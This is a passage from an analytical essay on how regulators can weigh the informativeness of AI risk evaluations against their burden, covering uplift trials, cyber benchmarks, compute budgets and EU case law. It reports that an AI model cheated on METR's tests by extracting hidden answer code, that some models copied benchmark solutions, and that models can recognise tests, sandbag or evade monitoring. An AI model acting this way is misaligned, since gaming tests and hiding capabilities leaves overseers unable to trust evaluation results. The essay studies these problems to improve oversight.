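Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is equally compatible with AI cutting novices' success rate by three-quarters and multiplying it by more than two and a half.

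The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Participants spent about 22,600 hours in the laboratory, but so few succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a model that doubles the odds of success. If we start from a 5% chance that the model has this effect and assume a 5% false-alarm rate, a negative result lowers that chance only to 3.4%.

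The trial also recorded partial progress. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all the tasks and estimated that AI raises success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. That range makes a very large effect unlikely. But they added the pooled analysis because completion rates were low, so it deserves less weight than the analysis they had planned.

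The trial did show something that a question set could not, which is that models that outperform experts on written biology tests were of modest help to novices at the bench. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model. The result applies to novices with four hours of training in using AI and to models from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it as a worst-case estimate. A regulator that wanted a similar trial of a newer model could learn more by requiring a larger pilot study first and including the intermediate steps in the main outcome.

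METR ran into a different problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR usually estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete on half its attempts. For an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR had estimated a horizon of 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. Despite the wide range, that estimate was precise enough to support METR's conclusion that the model was a low-risk improvement on its predecessor.

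METR (2026) could not obtain a usable time horizon for Sol because it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer. METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, which gives a time horizon of 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Counting cheating as success would give over 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks.

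METR also tried discarding the attempts that involved cheating. This gave an estimate of 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, or from less than two working days to more than five years of full-time work. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model. Sol therefore looks unremarkable or far ahead of its rivals depending on the scoring rule, and METR does not consider any of the three figures robust.

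METR still concluded that Sol would not be able to fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. The conclusion may well be right, but the time-horizon test contributed little to it. METR had set out to measure the model's capabilities, and the cheating instead provided evidence of how the model tends to behave.

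A score can also mislead because the tasks are faulty. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming problems from real open-source projects, and three experts checked each one before OpenAI published the set in August 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers re-examined 138 problems that one of the company's models had often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some of the automatic checks rejected correct solutions, for instance because they required a function name that the problem never mentioned.

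About 82 of the benchmark's problems were faulty. If the rest were sound, a model that solved all of them and none of the faulty ones would score about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. However, OpenAI also found signs that every leading model it tested had seen some of the problems or solutions during training. Its own GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The benchmark could therefore make a model look worse or better than it was.

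OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-Bench Pro but withdrew the advice later in 2026, after another audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. The leading score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, the model that scored 80.3% must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least a tenth of the set.

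Some automatic checks were so lax that an incomplete solution could pass. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

These benchmarks measure programming ability, not danger, but OpenAI writes that such results inform its safety decisions. The worst fault in a dangerous-capability evaluation is a check that rejects correct solutions, because it makes a capable model look harmless.

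In their cyber example in the *Science* article, Mougan and colleagues suggest that a test is arguably suitable if it is specific and realistic enough and there is no preliminary evidence that it lacks sensitivity or rigour. The audits also cast doubt on this last condition, because a lack of evidence may only mean that nobody has looked for it. Developers used SWE-bench Verified for a year and a half before OpenAI published these findings, and the audit needed at least six engineers to review each problem. A regulator should have experts check a sample of a test's tasks before requiring it.

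### When a model recognises the test

All these tests rely on the assumption that a model behaves much the same way in a test as in use. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, calls this a "silent assumption" of safety benchmarks. The assumption may fail if the model can tell it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Such a model might refuse a harmful request it would otherwise grant, or deliberately perform badly on a hacking task (sandbagging).

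Good behaviour is then weaker evidence of safety, because a dangerous model that recognises the test would also behave well. Suppose half of the dangerous models that Test A would normally catch recognise it and hide what they can do. The detection rate falls from 90% to 45%, and a clear result leaves a 3.1% chance of danger instead of 0.6%. A flag still raises the chance from 5% to 19%, so evaluation awareness weakens a reassuring result more than an alarming one.

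*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to judge whether a frontier model was misaligned, meaning inclined to act against its developer's intentions. The model had said so often that it was being tested that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable. METR observed that Sol also reasoned about the evaluation environment. It added that it might become more worried if future models showed much less bad behaviour, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

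It is unclear how often awareness of being tested changes what a model does. Researchers can count how often a model mentions a test, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Some also look for signs of recognition in the model's internal activity, but *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites a warning that the prompt's format can distort these measurements.

Awareness of being tested does not always make a model look safer. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) distinguishes several ways a model may interpret a test and links one of them, treating the prompt as a test of its abilities, to compliance with the request. In that case, the test could overstate the danger. The paper therefore recommends that testers report how often a model interprets the test in each way, rather than a single figure for how far they have suppressed its awareness.

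The Code requires developers to minimise the risk of deception during evaluations, and its examples of good practice include inspecting the model's reasoning and documenting how the test environment differs from the real world. These measures help, but they depend partly on the model's written reasoning matching its actual reasoning. Deception is probably less of a risk in a trial like the one in Cambridge, because the models were answering ordinary questions from people doing real laboratory work.

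### Do evaluations reveal enough to justify a legal duty?

Someone who opposes mandatory testing could argue that regulators should not impose a large burden for such uncertain results. The best support for this view comes from researchers who worry about catastrophic risks. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that a test can establish a lower bound on a model's capabilities but never an upper bound, because a model that fails a task may still have an ability that the testers did not find a way to elicit.

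Their main example comes from cyber testing. In one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the instances of a common software flaw. When another team gave the same model better tools and a better procedure, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed repeated attempts. A regulator who had relied on the first result would have badly underestimated what the model could do. More computing power can have a similar effect, as the next section explains.

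Barnett and Thiergart add that evaluations cannot reliably find dangers nobody has thought of or predict what future models will do. They also think evaluations cannot properly assess a model that acts on its own, because it might use abilities its testers never discovered. More broadly, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, find no stable scientific consensus on how to manage the risks of the most advanced models. Neither paper concludes that developers should stop testing. Barnett and Thiergart consider evaluations valuable but do not want society to rely on them as its main protection.

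The usual reply is that a lower bound can be enough to change a decision. If a test shows that a model can find and exploit serious software flaws, the developer knows it needs safeguards against at least that, even if the model's full ability is unknown. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company treats all three models in the GPT-5.6 family as "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, and that it adapted its safeguards to what each model can do. This is OpenAI's own account, and it might have added some of those safeguards anyway, but the example shows how a capability finding can lead to action without an upper bound.

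The reply works well when the test finds a dangerous capability, but it doesn't help much when the test finds nothing. When a developer judges a model's risk acceptable under the Code, a low score will often be part of the reason. The developer is then treating the score as an upper bound on the model's capability, though Barnett and Thiergart say a score cannot provide one.

Still, they go too far when they write that tests "do not provide strong evidence about the lack of capabilities". The strength of the evidence depends on how hard the testers tried. When Test B finds nothing, the chance of danger falls by more than half, even though the test misses 40% of dangerous models. The GPT-4 Turbo example shows that a weak attempt is poor evidence, and a regulator can respond by requiring a stronger one.

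For misuse, one can also define how strong the attempt should be. Barnett and Thiergart accept that testers only need to find what an attacker could find, and the Code similarly requires developers to match the elicitation skills of the relevant attackers. This is realistic if the attackers are amateurs, but much harder if they work for a government, or if anyone can download the model and keep improving their methods for years.

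Developers have often provided little evidence of such effort. The Future of Life Institute compared eight companies and found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported how they had tried to bring out their models' abilities. It found no mention of this from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. Time is also a constraint. Under the Code, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations, but some outside testers told Axios that they now get only days with a model.

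The case for a legal duty is therefore strongest for misuse risks, provided that the duty covers how well the developer tries to get a high score as well as the test itself. A regulator could reasonably reject a low score from a developer that cannot show how it tried to get a higher one. Before a human trial, the regulator could ask for the smallest effect the trial could detect.

The case for requiring an evaluation is weaker when the risk is that a model acts against its developer's wishes. A test can still reveal bad behaviour and justify a delay or new safeguards, but finding no bad behaviour is less informative if the model may have recognised the test. METR argues that a traditional pre-release test cannot check whether models are merely getting better at evading monitoring, and that doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. Such access would make the evaluation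 more informative but also considerably more intrusive.

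## Whether a cheaper evaluation would tell as much

An evaluation can be informative enough to require and still burden the developer more than it has to. The second legal test, necessity, addresses this problem. Mougan and colleagues call an evaluation necessary if no other is at least as effective and less burdensome.

To test necessity, the regulator therefore compares evaluations with each other. This can rule out a wasteful way of learning something, but it can't determine how much the regulator should try to learn. That requires balancing, which the next section covers.

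### The burden-effectiveness frontier

Mougan and colleagues represent the choice of evaluation on a graph of burden against effectiveness. Each evaluation method, such as a particular benchmark, forms a curve, and each point on the curve is the method run with a specific number of tasks, set of tools and computing budget. Adding tasks or tools moves the evaluation along the curve, usually making it both more informative and more burdensome. The burden-effectiveness frontier consists of the evaluations for which any alternative that is better on one measure is worse on the other. Only evaluations on this frontier are necessary.

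In this invented example, a regulator has four tests for the same danger, all with the same false-alarm rate.

| Evaluation | Burden | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Question set | €5,000 | 30% |
| Agent tasks, short runs | €40,000 | 60% |
| Agent tasks, long runs | €150,000 | 85% |
| Expert red-teaming | €200,000 | 80% |

The regulator could not require the red-teaming, because the long agent runs detect more and cost less. The other three evaluations all pass the necessity test, although the most expensive costs 30 times as much as the cheapest. If the regulator needed a detection rate of at least 50%, it could not require the question set either, because the question set would fail the suitability test.

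### Why "equally effective" needs judgement

The example is easy because a single number measures everything a test reveals. In practice, tests can be informative in different ways. One cyber test may be more realistic while another covers more kinds of flaw, so neither is simply more informative than the other.

Comparing tests on more measures makes it much harder to rule any of them out. Suppose we compare two tests on one measure of information and one of burden, and each test is equally likely to do better on either. One test will then beat the other on both measures half the time. If we instead use six measures, the four criteria from the previous section plus resources and intrusiveness, the chance that one test does better on all of them is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%. Real measures are correlated, so the true share is higher, but a strict reading of necessity would still allow most tests.

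Measurement error makes the comparison harder, because a small difference between two tests may come from the choice of tasks or the test procedure. Mougan and colleagues therefore propose two steps. Evaluators first choose measures that cover the different dimensions of informational value and allow for uncertainty in each. When the evidence doesn't settle the comparison, someone then has to judge whether the remaining differences matter for the risk, the model and its use. If the differences are negligible, the tests count as equally effective and only the least burdensome one is necessary.

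The necessity test depends mostly on that last judgement, and a developer and a regulator will often disagree about what is negligible. It would help to ask whether the difference could change what the developer has to do. Extra realism matters a great deal if it could turn a release into a delay, but very little if the developer would add the same safeguards either way.

### Three ways to test for software flaws

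Mougan and colleagues test the idea on one scenario, in which a malicious person uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. They compare the benchmarks HonestCyberEval, BountyBench and CyberGym.

The simplest evaluation is *HonestCyberEval* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2024), which used a version of the web server Nginx containing 14 planted flaws from a hacking competition. The model received the faulty file and the type of error to trigger, and had up to 15 attempts per flaw to write an input that caused the error. OpenAI's o1-preview triggered 13 of the 14 flaws for $105.54 in total, and the smaller o3-mini triggered 10 for $8.47.

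A model that fails with so much help is unlikely to manage a real attack. Success is weaker evidence that it could, because the testers have already done the searching. Failures still need to be checked, however. For one flaw, Claude 3.7 Sonnet attacked the right part of the server but never wrote a web address long enough to trigger the error. A person with some knowledge of hacking could have completed the attack.

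*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) is closer to the work of a security professional. It rebuilds 25 real systems with 40 known flaws, for which organisations had paid rewards of $10 to $30,485. Each flaw is used in three tasks. In Detect, the agent searches the system for a flaw without being told what to look for. In Exploit, it receives a description of the flaw and writes a working attack. In Patch, it repairs the flaw. With up to three attempts per task, the best scores were 12.5% on Detect, 67.5% on Exploit and 90% on Patch.

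These agents could often use a flaw (67.5%) but rarely find one (12.5%), a difference that a single overall score would have hidden. Zhang and colleagues also tested levels of help between these two extremes, such as naming only the general type of weakness, and the agents did better with more help.

Running BountyBench is cheap. Token costs add up to between $78 and $862 per agent, if the paper's figures are totals for each type of task, as they appear to be. Set-up is the larger burden, because each system needs its own software, servers and databases. Adding a system or task took the researchers up to tens of hours.

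A regulator who cares only about attackers could leave out Patch, which makes up a third of the tasks. For the agent that did best on Detect, this would cut the token cost from $202 to $157 without losing any information about its ability to attack. The regulator would need Patch only to judge whether defenders gain as much from the model as attackers do.

*CyberGym* is the largest of the three, with 1,507 real flaws from 188 projects. In the main setting, the agent gets a description of a flaw and has to search the code, typically almost 400,000 lines, and write an input that triggers the flaw. A script then checks that the input crashes the old version of the program and not the repaired one. Of the three other settings, the hardest gives the agent only the code, and the easiest also shows it the repair. GPT-4.1 succeeded 3.5% of the time in the hardest setting.

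| | HonestCyberEval | BountyBench | CyberGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws | 14 planted in one program | 40 from 25 real systems | 1,507 from 188 real projects |
| Range of flaws | memory errors in Nginx | most common types of security risk | memory errors in C and C++ programs |
| Best score in the original paper | 93% | 12.5% Detect, 67.5% Exploit | 22% |
| Token cost per model | up to $327 | up to $862 | about $3,000 |
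| Main burden | very little | setting up the systems | computing |

CyberGym gives more precise results than BountyBench because it has more tasks. Five successes out of 40 on BountyBench's Detect tasks give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5% to 26%, while Claude Sonnet 4's 17.9% on CyberGym has a margin of about 2 percentage points either way. Running CyberGym's random subset of 300 tasks instead would cost about $600 and widen the margin to about 4 points. A regulator could reasonably doubt that the full set's 2 extra points of precision are worth another $2,400.

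Mougan and colleagues conclude that each method includes necessary evaluations. HonestCyberEval has the lowest burden, BountyBench separates the stages of an attack, and CyberGym covers the most flaws. BountyBench requires more staff time, while CyberGym requires more computing. All three therefore plausibly lie on the frontier.

But the article gives no figures to support this, and it seems doubtful that HonestCyberEval is necessary. CyberGym costs about $2 per task, while HonestCyberEval cost $3 per flaw with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and $7.50 with o1-preview. A sample of 14 CyberGym tasks in the easiest setting might therefore cost about $30. That would be as cheap as running HonestCyberEval with many models, and the sample would use real flaws instead of planted ones. The comparison is rough, because the models and the number of attempts differ and CyberGym may take longer to install. Still,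 a regulator would have to make a comparison like this before calling HonestCyberEval necessary.

### How newer models change the comparison

HonestCyberEval left little room for higher scores in 2024, when o1-preview missed only one flaw. Today's most capable models are almost certain to pass, so a pass reveals very little about them. The benchmark could still help a developer show that a much weaker model is harmless.

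CyberGym stayed difficult for only a little longer. Tech Jack Solutions, a website that collects published scores, lists 51% for Claude Opus 4.5, 67% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 83.1% for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic obtained the last figure by running all 1,507 tasks in April 2026, less than a year after the benchmark appeared. Developers use their own tools and settings, so these scores are not strictly comparable with those in the original paper, but the rise is far too large for these differences to explain.

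According to the online essay *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, Anthropic had already written in its report on Claude Opus 4.6 that it could "no longer use current benchmarks to track capability progression". Opus 4.6 had scored 66% on CyberGym, so the benchmark was not fully saturated then, and at 83% it can still reveal some differences between models. It is much less useful for showing that a leading model is safe, because such a model will now solve most of the tasks.

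BountyBench is harder to judge because the scores above are from early 2025 models. Patch was nearly saturated even then. Detect left plenty of room for improvement, but it may not anymore, given what happened to CyberGym.

Developers have turned to harder tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists no CyberGym score. It reports 42.4% on ExploitGym and 100% on ExploitBench, both of which measure whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that models might have seen the older flaws in training, so it built a new version of ExploitBench using flaws from the previous three months. Astra scored 39% on the new version, and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%. The new flaws may also be harder to exploit, but either way the new version reveals much more about Astra than a test on which it gets a perfect score.

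Anthropic likewise names ExploitBench and ExploitGym among the tests in its report on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Outside testers have built harder suites. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges in the FrontierCyber suite, 39% of the hard ones and none in the top "Elite" category. Sol had solved 14% of the easy challenges and 17% of the hard ones, so the difficulty labels are evidently approximate.

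The frontier therefore depends on the model and the date. If a regulator requires a particular benchmark, that benchmark may within a year become a burden that yields little information. It would be safer to require a test that the best models do not yet pass. This is easier if new tests are cheap to build, and Shi and colleagues automated much of the work of turning published flaws into test environments for CyberGym-E2E.

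### What a larger computing budget reveals

The graph in the *Science* article is a sketch without data. *More compute, more capability* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), provides measured curves for one kind of burden, the test-time compute a model may use on each task. AISI ran leading models on the same tasks with small and large compute budgets and recorded how their scores changed.

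On AISI's own cyber tasks, success rose steadily with the token budget. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only when they could use 10 million tokens or more, and some tasks took up to 50 million. A tester who set the limit below 10 million would have recorded all of these as failures.

The effect on the time horizon was larger. AISI uses the 80% time horizon, which is stricter than METR's version because a model has to succeed on 80% of its attempts instead of half. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the horizon of the best current models from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. A budget 20 times as large made the models look seven times as capable by this measure.

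A small token budget limits results most on long tasks. AISI found that the number of tokens a model needs rises with the time a skilled person would take, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour-long one. A budget of 2.5 million tokens is therefore ample for short tasks but far too small for long ones. In "The Last Ones", one of AISI's simulated networks, an attack would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

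Testing with a small token budget also understates how fast models are improving, because newer models make better use of extra compute. For models released over the past year, AISI estimated an improvement trend about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A regulator who relied on the cheaper test would underestimate both the current danger and how quickly it will grow.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues found in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) that larger compute budgets don't help everywhere. They ran six models on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, five times per task in each of two conditions. The table shows the average gain from exceeding the budget testers usually allow.

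| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

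The gains on the first two benchmarks varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems. Some gains were also small partly because the starting point was high. AISI reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results on the two software benchmarks by about 25%, but most testers already allow more than 1 million. On HealthBench, every model stopped improving within 16,000 tokens, so a regulator who demanded 10 million for a similar test would add burden and learn almost nothing.

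A better procedure can help more than a larger token budget. On SWE-Bench Pro, nearly doubling the budget added 0.3 points, while letting the model submit more than one answer added 14.4. Models achieved 90% of that gain within four submissions. The benchmark's faulty tasks make both figures less certain, but the difference is very large. A single-answer test with 30 million tokens is probably a worse trade-off than a test with half the tokens and a few more submissions.

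### The minimum informative budget

A low score may only mean that the model ran out of tokens, so testers need to know when a budget is large enough. AISI is working on a "minimum informative budget", found by raising the budget until the model stops reaching harder tasks. With a smaller budget, testers can't tell whether a low score reflects the model's ability or the limits of the test. Adding compute beyond that point increases the burden but provides little more information.

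McFadyen and colleagues use a similar check on the overall score. They compare the score at the full budget with the score at half of it:

slope = (score at full budget − score at half budget) / log₁₀(2)

The slope is the number of points the score would gain if it kept rising at the same rate through a tenfold increase in the budget. They treat growth as weak if the slope is below 1 point. For example, a model that scores 60% with 25 million tokens and 62% with 50 million has a slope of 2 / 0.301, or about 6.6 points, so the budget is still too small. If the second score were 60.2%, the slope would be about 0.7 and the tester could stop.

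By this standard, even 50 million tokens were too few for AISI's cyber tasks, because all ten models' scores were still rising. The required budget may also keep growing. In a test by Epoch AI, one recent model used up to a billion tokens to rebuild existing software from scratch. METR points out in a note on measuring agents' abilities that a plateau score has no clear meaning if scores never level off.

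A flat curve may mean that the model has reached its limit, or that the tools and procedure are holding it back. McFadyen and colleagues warn that weak growth in their tests does not rule out larger gains with different tools. Testing at the minimum informative budget therefore makes a low score more credible, but only for the method the tester used.

For misuse risks, the attacker's resources are another guide to when testing can stop. An amateur criminal will not spend thousands of dollars on a single attempt, so a test with a modest budget may be enough for that threat, as long as the regulator allows for falling prices.

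A run normally stops when the model succeeds, so failures account for most of the cost of a large budget. Convincing evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability is therefore much more expensive than evidence that it has one. If a model fails all five attempts at each of 30 tasks, with 50 million tokens per attempt, the failures use 7.5 billion tokens. That costs $75,000 at $10 per million, OpenAI's list price for GPT-6 Astra's input. With 2.5 million tokens per attempt, the same failures would cost $3,750.

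### Fewer tasks for the same result

Testers can also save money by using fewer tasks, and the savings are large for question sets. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* describes research that cut the computing for HELM, a large set of language tests, by a factor of 100 to 200 while keeping nearly the same ranking of models. Another project, tinyBenchmarks, reduced a set of 14,000 questions to 100 and estimated the full score with an error of about 2%.

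This works because many questions do little to separate one model from another. tinyBenchmarks relies on item response theory, a method that also underlies many school exams. In a common version, each question has a difficulty b and a sharpness a, and each model has an ability θ:

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Two models with abilities of −1 and 1 have a 12% and an 88% chance, respectively, of correctly answering a question with difficulty 0 and sharpness 2, so the question separates them well. If the difficulty is 4, both have a chance close to zero, and the question is almost useless for comparing them. The tester estimates these values from earlier models' answers and keeps only the most useful questions.

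Agent benchmarks offer much smaller savings. The best method the EvalEval Coalition describes keeps only tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier attempts solved, which cuts the cost by a factor of 2 to 3.5. Each remaining task still requires a long run, and results may differ between runs.

Tests in which the model or agent trains other models can hardly be made cheaper, because they measure the training itself. OpenAI offers a version of PaperBench, the benchmark in which agents replicate research papers, that skips running the code. It costs less than half as much, but it no longer shows whether the replication works.

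### A ranking is not a danger level

Researchers judge a shortened benchmark mainly by whether it ranks models in the same order as the full one. That may be enough for a company choosing between two models, but a regulator needs to know whether a model can do something dangerous, and a correct ranking doesn't show that.

A cyber test might have 100 tasks, of which 50 are easy, 30 are medium and 20 are hard. Models A and B both solve all the easy tasks. A solves 10 of the medium tasks and B solves 20. A tester who runs only the medium tasks will correctly rank B above A with 70% fewer tasks. But B would get the same score whether it could solve none of the hard tasks or six of them, and the hard tasks may be the ones that matter for safety.

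The method for agent benchmarks drops the tasks that earlier models rarely solved, so it may remove the first signs of a new ability. AISI's tasks that took more than 10 million tokens would be obvious candidates for removal, since models with ordinary token budgets always failed them.

Random samples are safer if they are large enough. If a model could solve 30 of CyberGym's 1,507 tasks (an invented figure), a random sample of 100 would miss all 30 about 13% of the time. A sample of 300 would miss them all about 0.1% of the time. The smaller sample might be enough to rank models, yet too small to rule out a rare but serious ability.

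tinyBenchmarks does better than a mere ranking, because it estimates the score itself. But it learns which questions are useful from older models, and a new model with an unusual mix of strengths could make the estimate wrong. Even a perfect estimate would only be as good as the full test, so if nobody knows which score on the full test is dangerous, the short version can't supply the answer. A regulator could ask for evidence that a shortened test still detects the specific ability in question, including on the hardest tasks.

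### Sharing results and predicting expensive ones

The cheapest option is to reuse the results of an evaluation that somebody has already done. The EvalEval Coalition complains that a developer, a university, an auditor and a journalist may each pay to run the same model on the same benchmark. They usually publish only an overall score, so the next team can't check the results on individual tasks or build on the work.

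The Coalition wants testers to publish the result of every task in a common format, along with the prompts and tools they used, and runs a project called Every Eval Ever for this purpose. It estimates that using each expensive result twice would save more than all the methods for shortening benchmarks. The Coalition has an interest in the project and shows no calculation for agent tests, but the claim is plausible because halving the number of runs would save about as much as the low end of the factor of 2 to 3.5.

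Under the necessity test, a good shared result could make a new run unnecessary. The regulator would first have to check that the earlier tester used the same version of the model, suitable tools and a large enough token budget. A result at 2.5 million tokens, for example, doesn't show what the model can do with 50 million. The regulator may also want a new run if it doesn't trust the original tester. Before a release, outsiders usually have no results to share, so the developer is mostly limited to reusing test environments, grading methods and human results.

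Results from an older model are a poor substitute for testing the new one. AISI found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, even though they do better overall. An older model's success on a task therefore doesn't guarantee that the new one will succeed, and its failure is an even weaker guide to how the new one will do.

Evaluators might also predict the result of an expensive test from a cheap one. AISI is developing methods for this and lists whether they will work as an open question. Its data already allow a rough estimate of a task's token budget from the time a human needs, because the number of tokens grows roughly in proportion to that time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1. If a one-hour task takes 2 million tokens (an invented figure), a 20-hour task would take about 16 to 40 million. This fits The Last Ones, where models needed at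 least 30 million. But this estimate covers only the compute a successful run would use, and a model may still fail with that much.

Predicting the score is riskier. One recent model's time horizon rose sixfold, from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours, when AISI increased the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. Applying that factor to the best models' 2-hour horizon would have predicted 12 hours, close to the measured 14. But this is only one comparison, and AISI's finding that newer models gain more from extra compute suggests that predictions from older models will tend to be too low, which is the more serious error in a safety test.

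A developer could check a prediction without paying for the whole test. In the example with 30 failed tasks, it could pick 10 at random and give only those the full 50 million tokens per attempt, cutting the cost from $75,000 to $25,000. If the larger budget would have let the model solve 6 of the 30, the sample would miss all 6 only about 7% of the time.

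## How to weigh information against burden

A test can be excessive even if it is informative and the least burdensome way to learn what it reveals. Suppose the developer of a small translation model could conclusively rule out a biological risk only with an eight-week laboratory trial. Nothing less burdensome would be as conclusive, so the trial passes the necessity test. But there is so little reason to suspect the model that hardly anyone would think the trial worth the burden.

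Under the third legal test, balancing, a regulator may not require an evaluation whose burden clearly outweighs its benefit. Mougan and colleagues describe balancing as choosing a point on the burden-effectiveness frontier. If an evaluation clearly fails this test, the regulator should consider a less informative one with a lower burden.

### What the regulator should consider

To assess the benefit side, Mougan and colleagues would have the regulator look at the model's risk profile: how likely harm is, how severe it would be, and how certain those estimates are. The regulator should use the latest estimates, since they will change as results come in. If no estimates exist yet, it can start from early signs such as the training data, the development techniques, and the likely number of users.

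The burden of an evaluation depends partly on the developer's capacity. A €1 million evaluation is trivial for a company with €20 billion in revenue but could ruin a start-up with €3 million in the bank. The regulator should also consider how the developer plans to release the model and whether the developer created its own constraints.

In their *Science* article, Mougan and colleagues do not say how much each consideration should count, and the considerations can conflict. A start-up's limited capacity is a reason to test its model less, but the model may be as dangerous as a large company's, which is a reason to test it more. They call the final choice a "scientifically grounded normative judgment" and leave the method for making it to further research.

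### How much discretion the courts allow

A regulator that gets the balance slightly wrong will probably not lose in court. The European Court of Justice's *Gauweiler and Others* (2015) concerned a European Central Bank plan to buy the bonds of euro countries in financial difficulty. The Court held that the bank needed broad discretion because it had to make technical choices, forecasts and complex assessments. It looked only for a "manifest error of assessment", and disagreement with the bank's analysis was not enough to show one. The Court dealt with the balancing step in one paragraph, accepting that the bank had weighed the interests and avoided "manifestly disproportionate" disadvantages.

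Mougan and colleagues rely on Gauweiler and on a later case about ECB bond purchases, the European Court of Justice's *Heinrich Weiss and Others v Bundesregierung and Others* (2018). The same court's *Afton Chemical Limited v Secretary of State for Transport* (2010) is closer to AI testing. Afton, a manufacturer, challenged EU limits on MMT, a fuel additive that contains manganese. EU legislators had capped it at 6 milligrams of manganese per litre from 2011 and 2 milligrams from 2014, while the Commission was still developing a method for testing its risks. The Court allowed the legislators broad discretion in "an area of evolving and complex technology". According to InforMEA, a database of environmental law, the Court upheld the limits because reducing the risks to health and the environment outweighed Afton's economic interests.

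In Afton, the lack of an agreed test method did not prevent the EU from restricting the product. But the discretion in that case belonged to legislators. The AI Office only applies legislation, so a court might examine its decisions more closely.

The discretion also comes with procedural duties. In Gauweiler, the European Court of Justice required the European Central Bank to examine all the relevant facts carefully and impartially and to give adequate reasons. In Afton, the institutions had to show that they had taken all the relevant factors into account, and the Parliament pointed to a workshop on MMT at which Afton had spoken. If the AI Office demands a human uplift study, it should be able to produce a similar record of the alternatives it compared, the burden it expected, and the developer's response.

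Mendes (2016) found that EU courts have closely examined how the Commission makes technical assessments but have mostly stayed out of its judgements about the public interest. Her main example of close scrutiny is TU München, a 1991 case that Mougan and colleagues cite in support of discretion. Both readings can be right. A developer challenging the AI Office would have a better chance of winning if the Office had misunderstood a benchmark than if it had put more weight on safety than the developer would.

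Germany's constitutional court thinks the European court is too lenient. In its ruling on the bond purchases at issue in Weiss, the Bundesverfassungsgericht (2020) held that judges may not simply accept the ECB's assertions where the fundamental interests of member states are at stake. Nicolaides (2020), in *An Assessment of the Judgment*, quotes its finding that the bank "neither assessed nor substantiated" that its measures were proportionate. That dispute was about the division of power between the EU and its members, which an order to test an AI model would hardly affect. *Balancing Competences*, a comparison of the two courts, describes the European court's standard as "rather deferential", and the AI Office can probably rely on that. Still, a written account of how the Office weighed information against burden would be a good defence under either standard.

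### What a test is worth in money

Decision theory offers a way to do the weighing. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the value of information as the expected loss that a signal could save if someone used it optimally. For a risk evaluation, this means:

value of a test = expected loss of the best choice without the test − expected loss when making the best choice after each result

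The value is never negative, because the developer can always ignore the result. The test is worth running if its value exceeds its burden.

Tests A and B from the section on informativeness detect 90% and 60% of dangerous models, respectively, and both have a 10% false-alarm rate. The model again has a 5% chance of being dangerous. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model without safeguards would cause €2 billion of harm, and that safeguards costing €40 million would prevent all of it. All these figures are invented.

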